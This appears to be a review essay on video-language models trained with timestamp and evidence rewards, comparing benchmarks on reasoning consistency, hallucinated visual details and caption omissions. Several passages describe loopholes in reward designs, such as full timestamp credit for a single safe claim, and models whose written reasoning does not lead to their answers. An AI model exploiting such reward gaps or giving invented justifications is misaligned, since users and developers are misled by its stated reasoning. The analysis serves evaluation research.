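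**Video Attention Score** is a judge's rating of how much the reasoning appears to rely on specific visual details, such as colors, positions and on-screen text. It doesn't measure attention inside the network. The judge receives only text, not the video, and is instructed to score what the reasoning asserts, whether or not it is true. For the cooking clip, "She slices an orange carrot on a glass board" would probably score higher than "She slices something", although the carrot and the glass are invented.

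In one of the paper's examples, the question is what a video game player sees on leaving a building. Video-R1's reasoning concludes that the player sees teammates, because that would be typical of such games, but its final answer is smoke, which is correct.

The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks. "Claimed use of video" is the Video Attention Score.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Claimed use of video |
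|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted to reason | 47.3 | 55.5 | 44.3 |
| Video-R1 | 51.0 | 73.6 | 45.9 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 50.3 | 76.8 | 48.9 |
| VideoChat-R1.5 | 51.1 | 78.2 | 48.9 |
| VideoRFT | 51.3 | 79.5 | 60.8 |
| Video-R2 | 53.0 | 81.6 | 69.4 |

VideoChat-R1's training included an IoU reward that didn't check its reasoning. On 23 percent of the questions it answered correctly, its reasoning didn't lead to its answer. The figure was 44 percent for the model it started from, so reasoning became more consistent during training. We can't attribute this change to the IoU reward, because VideoChat-R1 also trained on other tasks, including questions with checked answers.

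The reasoning didn't clearly help the models answer correctly, either. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 51.9 percent of the questions right when it answered directly, more than any model in the table except Video-R2.

### Counting timestamps only when the answer agrees

Video-R2's own reward has three equally weighted parts: a correct answer, the right format and a timestamp score. The timestamp score takes four steps.

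1. A language model extracts every timestamped claim from the model's reasoning and from a reference. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the reference reasoning after receiving the correct answer.
2. A claim matches a reference claim if their times are within 2 seconds of each other and a program rates the two sentences as similar enough in meaning. Each reference claim can match only once.
3. The score is the share of the model's claims that match.
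4. A judge model checks whether the reasoning agrees with the final answer. If it doesn't, the timestamp score becomes 0.

Suppose the reference for the cooking clip lists washing at 0:00 and slicing at 0:12. The model writes that the woman rinses a tomato at 0:01, cuts it at 0:13 and drinks tea at 0:40. Two of the three claims match, so the score is 0.67. If the reasoning ends with her cutting a tomato but the final answer is "a carrot", the score is 0.

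This checks more than the timestamps, since the claim about tea would not match even with the right timestamp. But a sentence about slicing a carrot might be similar enough to pass, and the program ignores claims without timestamps. A model can also get the full score with a single safe claim.

Maaz and colleagues added the parts of the training one at a time.

| Training | Accuracy | Consistency | Claimed use of video |
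|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason | 47.3 | 55.5 | 44.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.9 | 96.8 | 69.7 |
| Plus GRPO on answer and format | 52.3 | 76.8 | 68.0 |
| Plus timestamp score | 52.7 | 77.5 | 69.9 |
| Plus agreement check | 53.0 | 81.6 | 69.4 |

The 68.0 in the third row is the average of the paper's results for all 11 benchmarks. It replaces the printed 61.5, which is the paper's figure for the six reasoning benchmarks alone. Maaz and colleagues describe a notable rise in reliance on the video when they add the timestamp score, but with the corrected figure, the rise is about 2 points, and supervised fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the untrained model.

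The drop in consistency from 96.8 to 76.8 percent is more informative because it compares the same model before and after GRPO with a reward that ignored what the reasoning said. Accuracy rose, but the reasoning led to the model's answer less often. Some of the drop could come from a change in which questions were counted, since the measure covers only those the model answered correctly. Adding the timestamp score recovered less than 1 point, and the agreement check recovered another 4.

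A stronger incentive can restore consistency but lower accuracy. When Maaz and colleagues rewarded agreement directly instead of using it as a condition, consistency reached 98.4 percent and accuracy fell to 49.3 percent.

Video-R2's lead in accuracy may also depend on the test setup. *Watching Itself Watch* (Dugad, Luo and Grauman, 2026) compared the same five trained models on 12 benchmarks. Video-R2 had the lowest average, 47.4 percent, and Video-R1 had the highest, 49.2 percent.

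Dugad and colleagues also measure reliance on the video more directly, by comparing the model's probabilities for each next word with and without the video. If "tomato" is just as likely without the video, the model is probably predicting the word from the text. They use this measure to decide which words need more training, but auditors could use it too. It would still miss some false statements, because a model can rely on the video and misread it.

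### Sound logic, invented details

A model's reasoning can agree with its answer and still misdescribe the video. Luo, Xue and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Drifts* that much of the faulty reasoning they examined was logically sound but started from invented visual details or from only part of the video. They call this "visual thinking drift".

Models answered the same questions under two prompts, one requesting a direct answer and the other requesting reasoning first, so that the effect of reasoning could be measured. The table gives results on four of the ten benchmarks used. VideoHallucer and EventHallusion test for hallucinations, and VSI-Bench tests spatial understanding.

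| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reasoning | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 59.2 | 54.7 | 68.7 | 67.0 |
| VideoHallucer | 51.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| EventHallusion | 64.5 | 67.3 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| VSI-Bench | 32.3 | 31.4 | 27.8 | 45.3 |

Reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on eight of the ten benchmarks but raised GPT-4o's on seven. These net changes understate how often reasoning made a right answer wrong, because the wrong answers it corrected offset some of the losses. On VideoHallucer, where a score fell by 7.7 points, at least 7.7 of every 100 items must have gone from right to wrong. Even GPT-4o answered a considerable share of questions better without reasoning. Reasoning helped with counting movements but hurt quick judgments, such as whether the scene changes.

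Luo and colleagues attribute drift to the way a model generates text. Once it has written that a man is holding a red ball, everything that follows depends partly on that sentence, and the model has no built-in step for checking it against the video. If each step independently has a chance ε of being wrong, a chain of T steps is free of errors with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ, which is about 67 percent for a 2 percent error rate and 20 steps. Taking the most common answer from 20 samples raised accuracy in most cases, which suggests that many errors differ between samples.

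The accuracy figures show that reasoning can do harm, but they don't measure the number of invented details. The evidence for invented details comes from reading examples of faulty reasoning.

Their remedy is a reward for citing visual evidence. A large vision-language model receives the video, the question and the correct answer, and lists the visual details that support the answer. During GRPO, a text-only judge decides whether the reasoning uses details from this list. If the reasoning does and the final answer is correct, the output gets an extra 0.3 reward. One true detail can be enough for the bonus, and there is no penalty for inventing others.

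The resulting model, Video-VER, averaged 4 points higher across the ten benchmarks than Qwen2.5-VL-7B did with reasoning, and scored 9 points higher on VideoHallucer. The average gain over Qwen2.5-VL-7B's direct answers was only about 1.7 points, so most of the improvement came from reversing the drop in scores that reasoning had caused. Video-VER's training also included supervised fine-tuning and other rewards, so the evidence reward may not account for the whole gain.

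Video-R1 used the same fine-tuning data as Video-VER but had no evidence reward. It scored 51.4 percent on EventHallusion, against 70.0 for Video-VER and 67.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reasoning. Video-R1's training seems to have made it hallucinate more on this test. Its rewards did not compare timestamps with annotations, so the result points to a risk of unchecked reasoning in general, not of timestamp rewards in particular.

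### Checking captions against human descriptions

Answering questions about a video is easier than describing it. *ARGUS*, a 2025 benchmark by Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, gives the example of a model that correctly confirmed there was one chameleon in a clip but described two in its caption. The benchmark therefore tests captions directly, using 500 videos with human descriptions that average 477 words. Models receive the prompt "Describe the video in great detail."

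1. A judge model, GPT-4o, compares each sentence of the caption with the human description. It labels the sentence as a summary, a visual description or an action, and decides whether the human description supports it.
2. An unsupported sentence costs 1 point. This includes a sentence that the human description neither confirms nor contradicts.
3. Supported actions in the wrong order cost 0.1 for each pair that is reversed.
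4. A program divides the total by the largest possible cost, (n − d) + 0.1 × d(d − 1)/2, where n is the number of sentences and d is the number of supported actions. The result, as a percentage, is the hallucination cost.

The omission cost reverses the comparison and checks whether the caption supports each sentence of the human description.

Suppose a model writes five sentences about the cooking clip, in this order: a woman stands in a kitchen, she washes a tomato, she fries the slices, she slices the tomato, and she wears a red apron. The human description supports everything but the apron, and it puts the slicing before the frying. The ARGUS score is 1.1 out of a possible 2.3, or 48 percent, although only one sentence in five lacks support. The percentage is high because supported actions add little to the possible total when there are few of them. The score would be the same if the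 woman really wore a red apron and the annotator hadn't mentioned it. An ARGUS score is therefore useful for comparing models, but it isn't the share of a caption that is false.

Rawal and colleagues tested 23 models. Gemini-2.0-Flash had the lowest hallucination cost, at 41 percent, followed by GPT-4o at about 44 percent. The 4-billion-parameter InternVL2 had the highest, at 80 percent. Most models had a higher omission cost than hallucination cost, and models that did badly on one tended to do badly on the other.

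An audit needs to measure both hallucinations and omissions, as the results for LLaVA-NeXT-Video show. The version trained with direct preference optimization had a hallucination cost of 45 percent, compared with 59 percent for the version without it. But its omission cost was 85 percent, compared with about 60 percent for Gemini-2.0-Flash, so it may have avoided errors partly by leaving out uncertain details.

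From the weakest models to the strongest, errors about actions decreased faster than errors about visual details. If the argument from shared perception is right, timestamp training should produce the same pattern. But these models differ in size, data and design, so the pattern may arise simply because descriptions of actions are easier to improve.

None of the 23 models tested in ARGUS comes from a published recipe for training with timestamp rewards, and the developers of the proprietary models haven't disclosed all their training. ARGUS therefore can't show how such a reward affects captions.

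Later work has used ARGUS mainly to test other changes. *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (2026) reports a hallucination cost of 55.1 and an omission cost of 73.3 for an unmodified model. When a method called FastVid kept only a tenth of the model's visual input, the hallucination cost fell to 51.5, making the model appear more truthful, but the omission cost rose to 79.0.

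*Beneath the Scores* (2026) reports hallucination and omission costs for Video-R1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 16, 32 or 64 frames, the hallucination cost was 0.66 to 0.68 and the omission cost was 0.83 to 0.84, so more frames alone evidently didn't fix the hallucinations and omissions in the model's text.

### People correcting newer captions

The ARGUS models are now old, but newer ones still make many mistakes. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) had people correct captions that six recent models wrote for 196 short clips. Each model wrote an overview of the clip and a timeline of three to five timed descriptions, so the task resembled dense captioning.

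Annotators rejected 34 percent of the 1,144 overviews. The rate ranged from 27.5 percent for Qwen3.8-Max to 47.4 percent for Qwen3.8-27B, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 41.5 percent. Many of the faults were small, and about a third of the corrections changed fewer than six words. A second person reviewed each correction but could see the first person's work, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would independently agree.

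Annotators found more errors when they checked each timed description separately than when they checked the overview. They recorded camera or shot mistakes in 2.7 percent of overviews, but in 12.8 percent of captions when they went through the timeline. A typical mistake is describing camera movement as movement of the subject. The timeline had a separate field for the shot, which probably explains part of the difference, but annotators also found more of every other kind of error. Auditors who read only a summary could therefore miss many errors in timed text.

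Automatic scores were little help in finding the bad captions. When one accepted and one rejected overview are picked at random, the word-overlap metric BLEU-4 scores the accepted one higher 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given the video and counted defects, did so 56 percent of the time. Its test was harder because Khedia and colleagues had it count defects in the overview and timeline together, but the result is still a reason for caution about using a single judge's score as a reward. Checking individual claims may work better. Gao and colleagues report that their claim-checked model scored 10.6 points above a similar-sized Qwen3-VL model in an EventHallusion test of captions.

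### Why the reward may not be to blame

An audit can show that a model writes unsupported text, but not why. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a hallucination cost just below 50 percent on ARGUS before any training with a timestamp reward. If a model trained from it also hallucinates, it may have inherited the fault. DOVE's low scores for released grounding models also don't show where the fault came from.

VideoChat-R1 comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. Its reasoning was more consistent than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, but its DREAM-1K captions were slightly worse when both models reasoned first. Both results could be right, since a model's reasoning can lead to its answer more reliably even as its captions get slightly worse. Neither result separates the effect of the IoU reward from that of the rest of the training.

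Using models as judges adds further uncertainty. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) had judge models check reasoning about still images step by step. The best judge's labels correlated with human labels at 0.93 on which steps described the image, but only at 0.69 on whether those descriptions were accurate. A small difference between two models could therefore reflect the judge's errors, especially if one model's writing style makes the judge more likely to label its descriptions accurate.

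### Does false reasoning matter?

A defender of timestamp rewards could reply that reasoning is scratch work. On this view, a user who wants to know when the slicing starts needs the right timestamps, and a false statement about a carrot in the reasoning does no harm if those are correct.

Some evidence suggests that a model's written reasoning has little influence on its answer. Video-R1's reasoning didn't lead to its answer on 26 percent of the questions it got right. Uppaal and colleagues argue that a model can reach its answer by a shortcut and then write the reasoning to justify it. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that answered a question wrongly with the visual input and correctly without it. When Zheng and colleagues turned off reasoning in their trained grounding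 model, its Charades-STA score didn't change. If the reasoning does have so little influence, correcting it may not be worth a loss of accuracy like the one Maaz and colleagues saw when they rewarded agreement directly.

Reasoning can matter even to users who never read it, because the answer may depend on it. In tests by Luo and colleagues, asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

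A reward that checks only timestamps is inadequate when people rely on the model's reasoning. Suppose an investigator asks when a worker climbed a ladder. The model reasons that "the worker, wearing a helmet, starts climbing at 0:40" and gives the interval 0:40 to 0:52. The interval is correct, but the worker had no helmet. An investigator who copies the sentence into an accident report is treating it as a description of the video, although training treated it only as a step toward the interval. The accurate timestamp may make the mistake more convincing.

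TimeThink attaches an observation to each interval it cites, which looks like evidence that a user can check. With a short clip, the user can open the interval and look for the helmet. Someone reviewing hours of footage may not have time, and someone who can't see the video can't check at all. Developers also read reasoning to find out why a model failed, and an invented explanation could lead them to fix the wrong thing.

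Hiding the reasoning would keep users from seeing its false details, but it would also remove an explanation that some users want. If an application shows the reasoning, the factual statements in it need the same checks as a caption.
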